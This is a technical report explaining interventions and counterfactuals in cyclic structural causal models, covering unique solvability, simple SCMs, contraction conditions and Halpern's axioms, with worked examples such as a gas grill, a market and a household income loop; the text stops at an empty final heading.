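# Interventions in cyclic and recursive structural causal models

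## What is a structural causal model, and what is a cyclic one?

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one for each variable in a system, together with a probability distribution over the system's external inputs. Researchers use these models to work out what would happen if someone changed part of the system, such as a tax or the dose of a drug. An intervention is an edit to the equations. Most textbook models run in one direction, from causes to effects, and still have exactly one solution after any such edit. In a cyclic model, at least one variable depends on itself through a chain of equations, as when the price of a good depends on the quantity supplied, which in turn depends on the price. An intervention on a cyclic model can leave it with one solution, none or many. Statisticians, logicians and economists have built theory for this case, and the same difficulty arises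 in game theory, in the study of time travel, and wherever programs call or predict one another.

### Equations, arrows and interventions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces structural equations with the example of a gas grill. Three equations describe it:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

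The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and "Meat cooked" runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The connection, the igniter and the presence of meat each take the value 1 or 0. Gas level, Flame and Meat cooked are *endogenous* variables, which means the model's equations set their values. The other four are *exogenous*, which means their values come from outside the model. Suppose the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, someone presses the igniter and the meat is on the grill. Solving the equations in the order listed gives a gas level of 3, then a flame of 3, then well-done meat. One pass is enough because no equation uses a value computed later in the list. A model whose variables can be ordered this way is *acyclic*.

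Every SCM has a graph, with an arrow from one variable to another when changing the first can change the result of the second's equation. Here the arrows run from Gas level to Flame and from Flame to Meat cooked, with further arrows coming in from the exogenous variables. A variable gets no arrow if it appears in an equation without affecting the result, as Meat cooked would if "0 × Meat cooked" were added to the equation for Gas level. A model is cyclic if at least one path along the arrows returns to its starting point, and acyclic otherwise.

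Now suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, so that the flame is low whatever the gas and the igniter are doing. To represent this, the modeller replaces the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and leaves every other equation alone. This operation is called a *perfect intervention*, and its standard notation is do(Flame = 1). It removes all arrows into Flame from the graph. Solving the equations again gives rare meat, while the gas level stays at 3. A cook who presses the igniter and sees a low flame can infer that the gas is low, but a cook who has just made the flame low with kerosene learns nothing about the gas.

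The intervention has to delete the old equation as well as set the new value. If the modeller kept the old equation and added Flame = 1, the two would contradict each other, since the old equation gives 3. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, notes that Herbert Simon and Nicholas Rescher came close to the modern definition in 1966 but had no operator for deleting an equation, and so could not avoid this contradiction.

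*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) gives the general definition of an SCM, which allows loops. An SCM consists of a finite list of endogenous variables x, a finite list of exogenous variables e, a range of possible values for each variable, a function f, and a probability distribution over e under which the exogenous variables are independent of one another. Each endogenous variable has a structural equation xᵢ = fᵢ(x, e). A *solution* is an assignment of values to x that satisfies all the equations at once; when e is random, the solution is random too. The intervention do(xᵢ = c) replaces fᵢ with the constant c.

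### Counterfactuals

We use interventions to predict the effects of a change in general, whereas a counterfactual concerns a particular case that has already happened. For example, if a piece of meat came out well done, we can ask how it would have come out over a low flame. Pearl defines the value Y would have had if X had been x as the solution for Y in the altered model, with the exogenous variables at their actual values.

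Those values are often unknown, and Pearl gives three steps for the calculation. *Abduction* uses the evidence to update the probabilities of the exogenous variables. *Action* replaces the equation for X, and *prediction* solves the altered model with the updated probabilities. Suppose a cook puts meat on the grill only half the time. Then do(Flame = 1) yields rare meat with probability one half, because the rest of the time there is no meat to cook. But if the cook has found well-done meat, there was certainly meat on the grill, so the counterfactual probability that a low flame would have left it rare is one.

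The same calculation has a second form that suits models with loops. Bongers and colleagues copy every endogenous variable, so that the model contains an actual world and a hypothetical one, and both copies share the same exogenous variables. They then intervene on only one copy. This doubled system is called the *twin* model.

### Closing a loop

Take two endogenous variables, x and y, and two exogenous ones, e and u:

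x = 0.5y + e

y = 0.5x + u

In the equations x = 0.5y + e and y = 0.5x + u, each variable depends on the other, so neither equation can be solved first. Substituting the second into the first gives x = 0.25x + 0.5u + e, so x = (4/3)e + (2/3)u. By symmetry, y = (2/3)e + (4/3)u. Each pair of outside values e and u still determines exactly one x and one y, so a model can contain a loop and have a unique solution.

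A unit rise in e moves x by 4/3 and y by 2/3. The rise adds one unit to x directly. Half of that passes to y, and half of y's change passes back to x, adding another quarter. The next round adds a sixteenth, and so on, so the total change in x is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. For the general pair x = ay + e and y = bx + u, *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives the total change in x as 1/(1 − ab), which here is 1/(1 − 0.25). The rounds are only an aid to the arithmetic, since the equations contain no time. Whether the equations describe a process that settles down is a separate question.

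With u = 0, the intervention do(x = 1) removes the first equation, so e no longer matters and y = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Ni concludes that, in general, the effect of x on y under a perfect intervention is b, just as it would be if y had no influence on x, because the intervention removes that influence.

A unit rise in e raises y by 2/3, while setting x to 1 puts y at 1/2. The link from x to y is equally strong in both cases, since y changes by half as much as x. But x moves further after the rise in e, because it still takes y as an input and climbs to 4/3, while do(x = 1) holds it at 1. A smaller rise in e can produce the same values as the intervention. Starting from zero, a rise of 0.75 in e gives x = 1 and y = 0.5, exactly as do(x = 1) does. The two systems still respond differently to a further change. If u then rises by one, y goes up by 4/3 and x by 2/3 with the loop intact, whereas under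 do(x = 1), y goes up by one and x doesn't change.

In *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*, Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025) call the gentler kind of change a *shift*. A shift adds a constant to a variable's equation and keeps its inputs, so a unit rise in e is a shift of x. A *scale* multiplies the equation by a constant. Both are *functional interventions*, which replace an equation with another function of its inputs. A perfect intervention is the special case in which the new function is constant.

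If e and u are independent and equally variable, regressing y on x in passively observed data from the loop gives a slope of 0.8, whereas an experimenter who sets x would find 0.5. The two figures differ because, as Ni explains for loops in general, the noise in an equation is correlated with that equation's own inputs. A high u raises y, which raises x, so the regression slope includes part of u's effect on y.

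Counterfactuals are defined the same way in cyclic models as in acyclic ones. Saha and colleagues work through a model in which a household's consumption C and income I depend on each other: C = 0.5I + 1 plus household-specific noise, and I = 0.4C + 0.5 plus noise of its own. A reform multiplies the whole right-hand side of the income equation by 0.8 and then adds a supplement of 1. To find what the reform would have done for a household with consumption 2 and income 1, we first use the original equations to calculate its noise terms, which are 0.5 and −0.3. Solving the reformed equations with the same noise gives an income of about 1.95 and consumption of about 2.48. These values include the feedback under the reform, where extra income raises consumption, which in turn raises income.

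The do-notation is ambiguous about how long an intervention lasts. If each variable stands for a series of values over time, the result of intervening on a loop depends on whether the experimenter holds X fixed throughout or only "shocks" it once, as Glymour (2009) points out in *Causation and Statistical Inference*. This distinction rarely attracts attention in acyclic models, but in a loop, a variable that is free again after a shock responds to the shock's effects. The value of 0.5 for y assumes that x stays at 1.

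### One solution, none or many

Small changes to the two equations can produce very different behaviour. The pairs below have no exogenous terms. The second and third come from Bongers and colleagues.

| Equations | Solutions | After do(x = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5y, y = 0.5x | only x = 0, y = 0 | y = 0.5 |
| x = y + 1, y = x | none | y = 1 |
| x = y, y = x | every pair with x = y | y = 1 |

Each equation is a line in the plane, and a solution is a point where the two lines meet. The lines cross once in the top row, are parallel in the middle row, and coincide in the bottom row. In Ni's notation, a linear pair has a unique solution whenever ab ≠ 1. In the last two rows ab = 1, so the factor 1/(1 − ab) is undefined.

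Having many solutions is a problem for prediction because the equations no longer determine how often each value should occur. Bongers and colleagues observe that any probability distribution over the pairs with x = y is compatible with the bottom row. The number of solutions also depends on the values a variable may take. In *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, Halpern (2000) uses the same two equations with variables that can only be 0 or 1, so the only solutions are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Another of Halpern's examples pairs X = Y with Y = −X, over the values −1, 0 and 1. Its only solution is X = Y = 0, and fixing either variable also leaves only one possible value for the other.

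In all three rows of the table, do(x = 1) leaves exactly one value for y, even where the original equations had no solution. Interventions can also remove a model's only solution, so examining the original system is not enough to tell whether a solution exists after an intervention. Because of this possibility, Bongers and colleagues define an SCM without reference to its solutions, and a set of equations with no solution, or with several, still counts as one. Pearl's 2013 introduction instead assumes that each setting of the exogenous variables determines all the others.

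### Recursive models and real loops

The word "recursive" has two nearly opposite meanings in the literature. Economists and many statisticians call a model recursive when it has no loops, because its values can then follow one after another from a starting point. Halpern uses "recursive" and "acyclic" as synonyms, and Bongers and colleagues give "recursive" as another name for acyclic models. Programmers call a function recursive when its definition refers to the function itself, directly or through other functions, as in the Source Academy edition of *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*. A "non-recursive" model in an economics journal therefore contains a loop. From here on, this report describes models as acyclic or cyclic and uses "recursive" only for programs.

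Economists were debating the causal meaning of loops long before the do-notation existed. In *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, Wold and Strotz (1960) proposed that a system of mutually dependent equations either approximates an underlying causal chain without loops or describes its equilibrium. Halpern gives a similar account when asking whether any real causal system lacks a unique solution. In his account, supply and demand, or rabbits and wolves, affect each other over time, and the solutions of the equations that leave out time are the possible equilibria. Bongers and colleagues also treat the processes underlying such feedback systems as acyclic once time is included.

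On this view, a cyclic equation is shorthand for a process whose steps happen in order, and an intervention on it is shorthand for holding one variable fixed while the others adjust. The view fits markets and animal populations better than it fits some other loops, such as two functions that call each other and may never return a value, or a forecaster predicting someone whose choice depends on the forecast. Which loops should a modeller write as cyclic equations, and what does it mean to intervene on them?

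## When does an intervention leave exactly one solution?

An intervention can remove the only solution of a cyclic model, and a second intervention can bring one back. Bongers and colleagues demonstrate this with a model of five variables, but three of them are enough to produce the effect:

x₂ = x₃ + x₄ + e₁

x₃ = −x₄ + e₂

x₄ = x₂ + e₂

Substituting the second equation into the first cancels the x₄ terms and leaves x₂ = e₁ + e₂. The third equation then gives x₄ = e₁ + 2e₂, and the second gives x₃ = −e₁ − e₂. The exogenous values therefore determine all three variables.

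Under do(x₃ = 1), the first equation becomes x₂ = 1 + x₄ + e₁, while the third is still x₄ = x₂ + e₂. Substituting the third into the first gives x₂ = 1 + x₂ + e₂ + e₁. Here x₂ cancels, leaving 0 = 1 + e₁ + e₂, so the system has no solution unless e₁ + e₂ = −1, which has probability zero when e₁ and e₂ have continuous distributions. Adding do(x₄ = 1) removes the third equation as well, and the first then gives x₂ = 2 + e₁.

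| Intervention | Variables still free | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| none | x₂, x₃, x₄ | x₂ = e₁ + e₂, x₃ = −e₁ − e₂, x₄ = e₁ + 2e₂ |
| do(x₂ = 1) | x₃, x₄ | x₃ = −1, x₄ = 1 + e₂ |
| do(x₃ = 1) | x₂, x₄ | none |
| do(x₄ = 1) | x₂, x₃ | x₂ = e₁ + e₂, x₃ = −1 + e₂ |
| do(x₃ = 1, x₄ = 1) | x₂ | x₂ = 2 + e₁ |

This happens because x₄ affects itself by two routes, whose effects cancel until x₃ is fixed. On the shorter route, a unit rise in x₄ raises x₂ by one, which raises x₄ by one. On the longer route, the same rise lowers x₃ by one, which lowers x₂ by one and then x₄ by one. Fixing x₃ cuts the longer route, so any change in x₄ feeds back to x₄ in full through x₂. This is the case ab = 1, in which a linear pair has no unique solution.

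This failure can occur even if we admit only models whose original equations have a unique solution, as some authors do, because the three equations have one. And if the definition of an SCM required a solution, do(x₃ = 1) would not produce a model, so do(x₄ = 1) could not be applied next. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the theory, explains that when models are defined separately from their solutions, "interventions can always be defined". Interventions on different variables then give the same final model in either order, even if one order passes through a model with no solution.

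### Solving part of a model

After an intervention, the variables it did not fix must still satisfy their own equations. Whether they can depends only on those equations, with the other variables as inputs. Bongers and colleagues call a model *solvable with respect to* a subset O of the endogenous variables if some function takes the inputs of O's equations and returns values for O that satisfy all of those equations. The function must work for every value of the endogenous variables outside O and for almost every value of the exogenous variables, meaning that any exceptions have total probability zero. The model is *uniquely solvable with respect to* O if, in addition, no other values for O satisfy the equations.

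Their definition also requires the function to be measurable, so that its outputs have well-defined probabilities. Bongers and colleagues prove that if the equations of the whole model have a solution for almost every value of the exogenous variables, a measurable solution function exists. For unique solvability, the same is true of every subset of the variables, so it is enough to check that there is exactly one solution.

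In the example, if O = {x₂, x₃}, the inputs are x₄, e₁ and e₂. The second equation gives x₃, and the first then gives x₂, so the model is uniquely solvable with respect to this pair. If O = {x₂, x₄}, the inputs are x₃, e₁ and e₂, and the two equations have a solution only when x₃ + e₁ + e₂ = 0. Most values of x₃ therefore have no solution, so no function can return one for every value. An acyclic model never has this problem, because leaving some variables out does not change the order in which we compute the rest.

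If a model is uniquely solvable with respect to O, then fixing all the other endogenous variables leaves exactly one solution, whatever the values. But solvability does not carry over from smaller subsets to larger ones, or from larger to smaller. The *Supplement to "Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables"*, by Bongers, Forré and colleagues, gives a model in which the first equation has a solution only when x₂ = 1, the second is x₂ = x₂, which any value satisfies, and the third has a solution only when x₂ = −1. The first two equations together have the unique solution x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, and the last two have the unique solution x₂ = −1, x₃ = 1, but all three together have no solution.

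Another model in the supplement has exactly one solution, but some interventions leave it with none and others leave it with two. Its first equation is x₁ = x₁ + x₁² − x₂ + 1, which reduces to x₁² = x₂ − 1. Its second is x₂ = 1 when x₁ = 0, and otherwise x₂ = x₂ + 1, which has no solution. Without intervention, the only solution is therefore x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1. Fixing x₁ at 3 leaves no solution for x₂. Fixing x₂ at 5 leaves two solutions for x₁, 2 and −2.

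### Variables that depend on themselves

The smallest subset to check is a single variable. The full version of the opening example has a further equation, x₁ = x₁ − x₁² + αe₁², where α is a constant. Cancelling x₁ gives x₁² = αe₁². When e₁ is not zero, this has two solutions if α is positive, one positive and one negative, and no solutions if α is negative. If α = 0, the only solution is x₁ = 0.

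Bongers and colleagues draw an arrow from a variable to itself, a *self-cycle*, exactly when its own equation fails to determine it uniquely from the other variables. A variable can appear on both sides of its equation without having a self-cycle. With α = 0, for example, x₁ still appears on both sides, but the equation simplifies to x₁ = 0. Likewise, x = 0.5x + e simplifies to x = 2e. In a linear equation, a variable has a self-cycle only if its coefficient on the right-hand side is exactly 1, so that it cancels.

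Such an equation can express an equilibrium condition. In the supplement's market example, demand is D = β_D·P + e_D and supply is S = β_S·P + e_S, where P is the price, β_D is negative and β_S is positive. The market clears when D = S, but a structural equation for P needs P on its left-hand side, so Bongers and colleagues write the equivalent equation P = P + (D − S). The three equations have one solution, with P = (e_D − e_S)/(β_S − β_D).

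Because the price in this model has a self-cycle, fixing both demand D and supply S never leaves exactly one solution. No price satisfies the price equation if the two values differ, and every price does if they are equal. Fixing supply alone leaves one solution, because demand must then equal the fixed supply, and the demand equation gives the price. The model also determines counterfactual prices. If a regulator fixed supply at s and the price turned out to be p, fixing supply at s′ instead would have made the price p + (s′ − s)/β_D. With β_D = −2, ten extra units would have lowered the price by 5.

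### Simple models

The market example suggests either checking each intervention separately or restricting attention to models in which every perfect intervention leaves exactly one solution. Bongers and colleagues do the latter, and call an SCM *simple* if it is uniquely solvable with respect to every subset of its endogenous variables. Every acyclic SCM is simple. The market model is not, because of the self-cycle at the price, and neither is the opening example, because of the pair x₂ and x₄.

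The supplement's example of a simple SCM with loops is a row of masses joined by springs between two walls. At rest, the positions of neighbouring masses depend on each other. With two masses, three identical springs, and walls at 0 and L, the equations are q₁ = q₂/2 and q₂ = (q₁ + L)/2, and their only solution is q₁ = L/3, q₂ = 2L/3. Holding the first mass at L/2 puts the second at 3L/4. If we hold any of the masses in a longer row, each free stretch is still a row of springs between two fixed points, with one resting position.

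A simple model stays simple under any perfect intervention. In any subset of the intervened model's variables, those fixed by the intervention have constants for equations, and the others form a subset that was already uniquely solvable. If a linear model with real-valued variables is not uniquely solvable with respect to some subset, fixing every variable outside that subset leaves either no solution or infinitely many. Such a linear model is therefore simple if and only if it has exactly one solution under every perfect intervention, including the empty one that changes nothing.

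Simple models also remain simple under *marginalisation*, which means hiding some of the variables. We solve the hidden variables' equations in terms of everything else and substitute the results into the remaining equations. Bongers and colleagues prove that the smaller model gives the same answers as the original to observational, interventional and counterfactual questions about the remaining variables. This holds in any SCM that is uniquely solvable with respect to the hidden variables. In a simple SCM we can hide any variables, in any order.

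Otherwise, hiding one variable can give another a self-cycle, as hiding x₂ does in the opening example. Substituting x₂ = x₃ + x₄ + e₁ into the equation for x₄ gives x₄ = x₃ + x₄ + e₁ + e₂. No variable had a self-cycle before, but x₄ now depends on itself with coefficient 1. Its equation therefore no longer determines it, and we cannot go on to hide it. The equations for x₂ and x₄ already failed to determine the two variables together before we hid x₂.

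Some models have no smaller version that reproduces the effects of every intervention on the remaining variables. An example is the model x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, x₂ = x₂ and x₃ = 0. The first equation requires x₂ + x₃ = 0, so the model has no solution if we fix both x₂ and x₃ at 1. But any SCM for x₂ and x₃ alone would have a solution after that intervention, because the intervention would replace both of its equations.

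The last operation is the twin construction for counterfactuals, and the twin of a simple model is also simple. We can therefore fix any variables in the actual or the hypothetical world and get exactly one joint distribution over both, so every counterfactual about a perfect intervention has a definite answer. Saha and colleagues also prove that the twin construction gives the same counterfactual distributions as Pearl's abduction, action and prediction when the model is simple and its exogenous variables are independent and have a joint density.

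Because of these properties, work on cyclic models often assumes simplicity. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (Garcez Vicente, van Seeventer and Salehkaleybar, 2026) is about how to choose which background variables to adjust for when estimating a treatment's effect without an experiment. In its medical example, socioeconomic status affects lifestyle, lifestyle affects health, and health affects socioeconomic status. The paper assumes a simple SCM so that the distributions before and after an intervention are well defined. The assumption also guarantees a link between the graph and statistical independence, which needs separate treatment when there are loops.

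### Testing for simplicity

Three variables have seven non-empty subsets, and twenty have more than a million. In the supplement, Bongers and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the subsets in which every variable can reach every other along arrows inside the subset. Single variables count. The opening example has five such subsets: each variable alone, the pair x₂ and x₄, and all three together. Checking only the full set would have missed the problem, because the three equations together have a unique solution but the two for x₂ and x₄ do not.

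A linear model can be written as x = Bx + Γe, where the entry of B in row i and column j is the coefficient of xⱼ in the equation for xᵢ, and Γ holds the coefficients of the exogenous variables e. Moving the endogenous terms to one side gives (I − B)x = Γe, where I is the identity matrix. This has exactly one solution if I − B is invertible, that is, if its determinant is not zero. For a subset of the endogenous variables, the same test applies to the part of I − B that contains only their rows and columns.

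In the opening example, with the variables in the order x₂, x₃, x₄, the rows of I − B are (1, −1, −1), (0, 1, 1) and (−1, 0, 1), and the determinant is 1. Keeping only x₂ and x₄ leaves the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose determinant is 0. For the general pair x = ay + e and y = bx + u, the determinant is 1 − ab.

The determinant is zero only when the coefficients satisfy an exact relation, but a model with a determinant near zero is hardly more usable. If the coefficient of x₄ in the first equation is 0.9 instead of 1, do(x₃ = 1) leaves one solution, x₂ = 10 + 10e₁ + 9e₂, and an error in measuring e₁ produces an error ten times as large in x₂. In the market model, the determinant is zero because of how the modeller expressed the condition that supply equals demand, and it stays zero if the slopes change slightly.

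The supplement also gives a sufficient condition for I − B to be invertible on a linear subset, namely that every eigenvalue of the subset's part of B has absolute value below 1. The inverse is then the sum I + B + B² + B³ + …, where each successive power of B collects the effects that travel along one more arrow. This is the matrix version of the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, which gave the total effect of a change in a loop of two variables.

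Nonlinear models have no determinant to calculate, but a condition called *contraction* can take its place. Let f be the function that computes the right-hand sides of all the equations. It is a contraction if there is a constant κ below 1 such that, for any two assignments x and y and any exogenous values e,

‖f(x, e) − f(y, e)‖ ≤ κ‖x − y‖.

The bars denote a distance, such as ordinary straight-line distance. A contraction reduces the distance between any two points to at most κ times its original value. Saha and colleagues prove that an SCM with this property is simple if each variable ranges over a closed set of real numbers.

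The proof uses Banach's fixed-point theorem, by which a contraction of a complete metric space has exactly one fixed point. When all variables outside a subset O are held fixed, any two assignments differ only inside O, so the equations for O form a contraction with the same κ and have exactly one solution. The household model of consumption and income, C = 0.5I + 1 plus noise and I = 0.4C + 0.5 plus noise, satisfies the condition with κ = 0.5, because a change in either variable changes the other by at most half as much.

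Contraction is sufficient for simplicity but not necessary. The equations x = 2y + e and y = −3x + u magnify differences, but the model is still simple because 1 − ab = 7 is nonzero. Its solution is x = (e + 2u)/7 and y = (u − 3e)/7. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic feedback systems may violate the contraction condition somewhere in their range and still have unique equilibria. They add that contraction is hard to certify for a simulator whose equations nobody can inspect.

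### Interventions that rewrite an equation

A perfect intervention keeps a simple model simple because it only replaces equations with constants. A functional intervention can introduce a new equation, so the resulting model may not be simple. Saha and colleagues study shift-scale interventions, which replace a variable's function fⱼ with aⱼfⱼ + bⱼ. They prove that if the original model is a contraction and no scale factor aⱼ exceeds 1 in absolute value, the twin model remains simple after the intervention, so counterfactuals about the intervention are well defined. The shift bⱼ can be any size because adding a constant does not change the distance between two outputs.

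The result also covers successive shift-scale interventions on one variable. These amount to a single intervention whose scale factor is the product of the individual factors, and if none of the factors exceeds 1 in absolute value, neither does the product. For larger factors, Saha and colleagues give a separate criterion: the model remains a contraction as long as κ times the largest factor is below 1.

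Scaling up an equation can make a model's solution disappear. In the household model, a reform that multiplies the right-hand side of the income equation by a changes the feedback around the loop to 0.5 × 0.4a = 0.2a. With κ = 0.5, the criterion guarantees a unique solution for positive a below 2, but one exists for every positive a below 5. At a = 5, the income equation becomes I = 2C + 2.5 + 5e_I. Substituting C = 0.5I + 1 + e_C gives I = I + 4.5 + 2e_C + 5e_I. I cancels, so there is almost surely no solution, even though the original model was simple and the reform kept every arrow in its graph.

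Turkoglu, Sethuraman and Fekri (2026) note in *SCOUT* that an SCM "need not remain simple" under *soft* interventions, which change a variable's equation or its noise but keep its inputs. Their method, SCOUT, infers a cyclic graph from experiments without a record of which variables each experiment changed. It represents the equations with neural networks and rescales their weights during training so that both the original and the altered equations remain contractions. This guarantees a unique solution in the fitted model, but the real system may not have one. On data from SERGIO, a gene expression simulator, SCOUT outperformed competing methods but did not recover the graph perfectly. Turkoglu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the simulator, whose overall mechanism need not be a contraction.

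### Effects without a path

In an acyclic model, changing one variable can affect another only if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. A cyclic model can break this rule even when the intervention leaves exactly one solution. Bongers and colleagues, who credit the observation to Neal, use a model with four equations:

- x₁ = e
- x₂ = 1 if x₁ = x₃, and x₂ = x₂ + 1 otherwise
- x₃ = x₃
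- x₄ = x₃

The second equation can hold only if x₁ = x₃. The third allows any value of x₃. Together they force x₃ to equal x₁ and x₂ to equal 1, and the fourth equation makes x₄ equal to x₁. After do(x₁ = 5), the only solution has x₄ = 5, and after do(x₁ = 6), the only solution has x₄ = 6. Yet the only arrow from x₁ to another variable leads to x₂, and x₂ has no arrow to x₃ or x₄, so x₁ is not an *ancestor* of x₄.

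The effect arises because all the equations must hold at once. The equation for x₃ leaves its value open, so the equation for x₂ can determine it. Fixing x₃ at any value other than x₁ makes the second equation impossible to satisfy, so the model has no solution. The arrow from x₃ to x₄ is therefore just as misleading, since it suggests that we can control x₄ by setting x₃.

Bongers and colleagues give a condition that rules out x₁ affecting x₄ without a path between them. It concerns the set containing x₄ and all its ancestors except x₁. If the model is uniquely solvable with respect to this set, and each intervention on x₁ yields a single distribution for x₄, then those distributions can differ only if there is a path from x₁ to x₄. Without a path, x₁ doesn't appear in the set's equations, so they determine x₄ regardless of x₁. In the example, the set is {x₃, x₄}, and its equations x₃ =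 x₃ and x₄ = x₃ have infinitely many solutions, so the condition fails.

Simple models always meet the condition, so Bongers and colleagues use the graph to define causes in them. A variable is a direct cause of another if an arrow runs from the first to the second, and a cause if a directed path does. If changing one variable in an experiment shifts the distribution of another, there is a path from the first to the second. Finding no shift doesn't rule out a path, even in a model without loops. For example, suppose x₁ and e₂ are independent fair coin flips with values 1 and −1, and x₂ = x₁e₂. Then x₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability whatever value an experimenter gives x₁, even though x₁ appears in the equation for x₂.

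## What logic do counterfactuals follow when models contain loops?

A logic of counterfactuals consists of the inferences that hold whatever a model's equations are. Suppose Y would be 1 if we set W to 1, and W would be 1 if we set Y to 1. If every intervention on the model leaves exactly one solution, then both variables are 1 when nobody intervenes. Otherwise, they may not be. For example, the equations W = Y and Y = W, over the values 0 and 1, satisfy both premises, but their solutions include W = Y = 0 as well as W = Y = 1.

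Galles and Pearl proposed axioms for counterfactuals in structural causal models in 1997 and 1998, and Halpern extended them to models with loops in 2000. Halpern's models have finitely many variables with finitely many values each, and no variable appears in its own equation. He considers three classes of these models, each containing the one before: acyclic models, models with exactly one solution after every perfect intervention, and all models. The second class is the finite version of the simple SCMs.

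### Axioms for models with exactly one solution

Hold the exogenous variables at fixed values, and write [X ← x](Y = y) for the claim that Y = y in every solution after do(X = x). Here X can stand for one variable, several or none. Four axioms carry most of the content:

- *Effectiveness*: [X ← x](X = x). A variable takes the value we set it to.
- *Composition*: if [X ← x](W = w) and [X ← x](Y = y), then [X ← x, W ← w](Y = y). Setting W to the value it would have had anyway does not change Y.
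- *Reversibility*: if [X ← x, W ← w](Y = y) and [X ← x, Y ← y](W = w), then [X ← x](Y = y). If W = w and Y = y each produce the other, both hold when we set neither.
- *Recursiveness*: if X₀ affects X₁, X₁ affects X₂, and so on up to Xₖ, then Xₖ does not affect X₀.

One variable *affects* another if setting it can change the other, for some values of the exogenous variables and with some set of the remaining variables (possibly none) held fixed. In the gas grill model, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done, so composition implies that the meat would still be well done if someone set the flame to 3.

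*From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (Halpern, 2011) adds to reversibility the condition that Y and W be different variables. If they were allowed to be the same, both premises could be instances of effectiveness, which hold for any y, and the axiom would give Y every value at once.

An axiom system is *sound* for a class of models if everything provable from it holds in all of them, and *complete* if everything that holds in all of them is provable. Two minor axioms ensure that each variable takes exactly one of its possible values. Halpern proves that these two, together with propositional logic, effectiveness, composition and reversibility, are sound and complete for simple models. Replacing reversibility with recursiveness gives a sound and complete system for acyclic models.

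Reversibility still holds in acyclic models, because it follows from the other axioms. By recursiveness, at most one of W and Y affects the other. If W does not affect Y, then Y is y whether or not we set W. If Y does not affect W, then W is already w when we leave Y alone. By composition, setting W to w then makes no difference to Y. Y is y after that setting, so it is also y without it.

In a simple model with loops, the proof instead uses the fact that the model has exactly one solution, with or without interventions. Leaving X aside, suppose do(W = w) gives Y = y and do(Y = y) gives W = w. Both solutions then have W = w and Y = y. Neither intervention changes the equations for the remaining variables, so both solutions also solve the model after do(W = w, Y = y). Because that model has only one solution, the two are identical. The shared solution satisfies the original equation for Y,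 which do(W = w) left in place, and the original equation for W, which do(Y = y) left in place. It is therefore the original model's only solution, so Y = y without any intervention.

In Halpern's model X = Y, Y = −X, where both variables range over −1, 0 and 1, setting X to 1 makes Y equal to −1, but setting Y to −1 makes X equal to −1 rather than 1. The premises of reversibility therefore fail for X = 1 and Y = −1. They hold only for the solution X = Y = 0.

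The completeness proof also depends on reversibility. Halpern starts from a consistent set of claims that settles every counterfactual, and defines each variable's equation using the claims about its value when all the other variables are fixed. Reversibility rules out a second solution to these equations that conflicts with the claims. Suppose there were one, in which Z differs from its claimed value, and let W be another variable. Fixing either variable at its value in the second solution would then give the other its value in that solution. By reversibility, Z would have the conflicting value even when neither variable is fixed, which contradicts the claims.

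The shortest case of recursiveness is a ban on two-way influence: if X affects Y, then Y does not affect X. This ban alone does not make a model acyclic. Halpern's counterexample has three variables with the values 0, 1 and 2:

- X₀ = 2 if X₁ = 1, and 0 otherwise
- X₁ = 2 if X₂ = 1, and 0 otherwise
- X₂ = 2 if X₀ = 1, and 0 otherwise

No equation ever produces a 1, so all three variables are 0 without intervention. Setting X₁ to 1 makes X₀ equal to 2 but leaves X₂ at 0, because X₂ responds only when X₀ is 1. X₁ therefore affects only X₀. In the same way, X₀ affects only X₂, and X₂ affects only X₁, so the effects form a loop even though no two variables affect each other. Similar loops exist with more variables, so recursiveness needs a separate case for every loop length.

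### "In every solution" and "in some solution"

Outside the simple models, a claim about every solution can mislead. If X and Y can only be 0 or 1, the equations X = Y and Y = 1 − X have no solution. "X is 0 in every solution" and "X is 1 in every solution" are then both true, because there is no solution to serve as an exception. For the same reason, any contradiction holds in every solution of such a model.

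Models with several solutions raise a different difficulty. In the model W = Y, Y = W, every solution has W = 0 or W = 1, but neither value holds in every solution.

Halpern therefore adds a second kind of claim, ⟨X ← x⟩(Y = y), which is true if Y = y in at least one solution after do(X = x). It is the negation of the claim that Y ≠ y in every solution. In a simple model the two kinds of claim agree. In an arbitrary model we need both to express that an intervention makes Y equal to y in the ordinary sense, which means that a solution exists and Y = y in all solutions.

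The axioms for arbitrary models use the new claims. For composition, a solution in which W = w remains a solution after we set W to w, since removing an equation cannot exclude it, but new solutions can appear. Suppose the equations are A = B, B = min(A, W) and W = 1 − A, over 0 and 1. If A were 1, W and B would both be 0, contradicting A = B, so the only solution is A = B = 0, W = 1. After do(W = 1), the equation for B reduces to B = A, and A = B = 1 also becomes a solution. This model is a counterexample to the "every solution" version of composition, which Halpern describes as valid in arbitrary models. A is 0 and W is 1 in every solution of the original model, but A is not 0 in every solution after we set W to 1.

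Reversibility changes more. Suppose W = w in some solution after do(Y = y), and Y = y in some solution after do(W = w). Only when these two solutions agree on all the other variables can we conclude that W = w and Y = y in some solution without an intervention. In the model W = A, Y = 1 − A, A = B, B = A, for example, do(Y = 1) allows a solution with W = 1 and A = B = 1, and do(W = 1) allows a solution with Y = 1 and A = B = 0. But without an intervention W and Y are never both 1, because W equals A and Y equals 1 − A.

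In every model of this kind, fixing all the variables but one leaves exactly one solution, since the last variable's equation gives it a single value. So if Y has two possible values after do(X = 0), the model must contain an endogenous variable besides X and Y. In Halpern's example, X, Y and Z take the values 0 and 1, and each equals 1 when exactly one of the other two does. After do(X = 0), the remaining equations become Y = Z and Z = Y, so Y can be 0 or 1.

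### How hard is it to check consistency?

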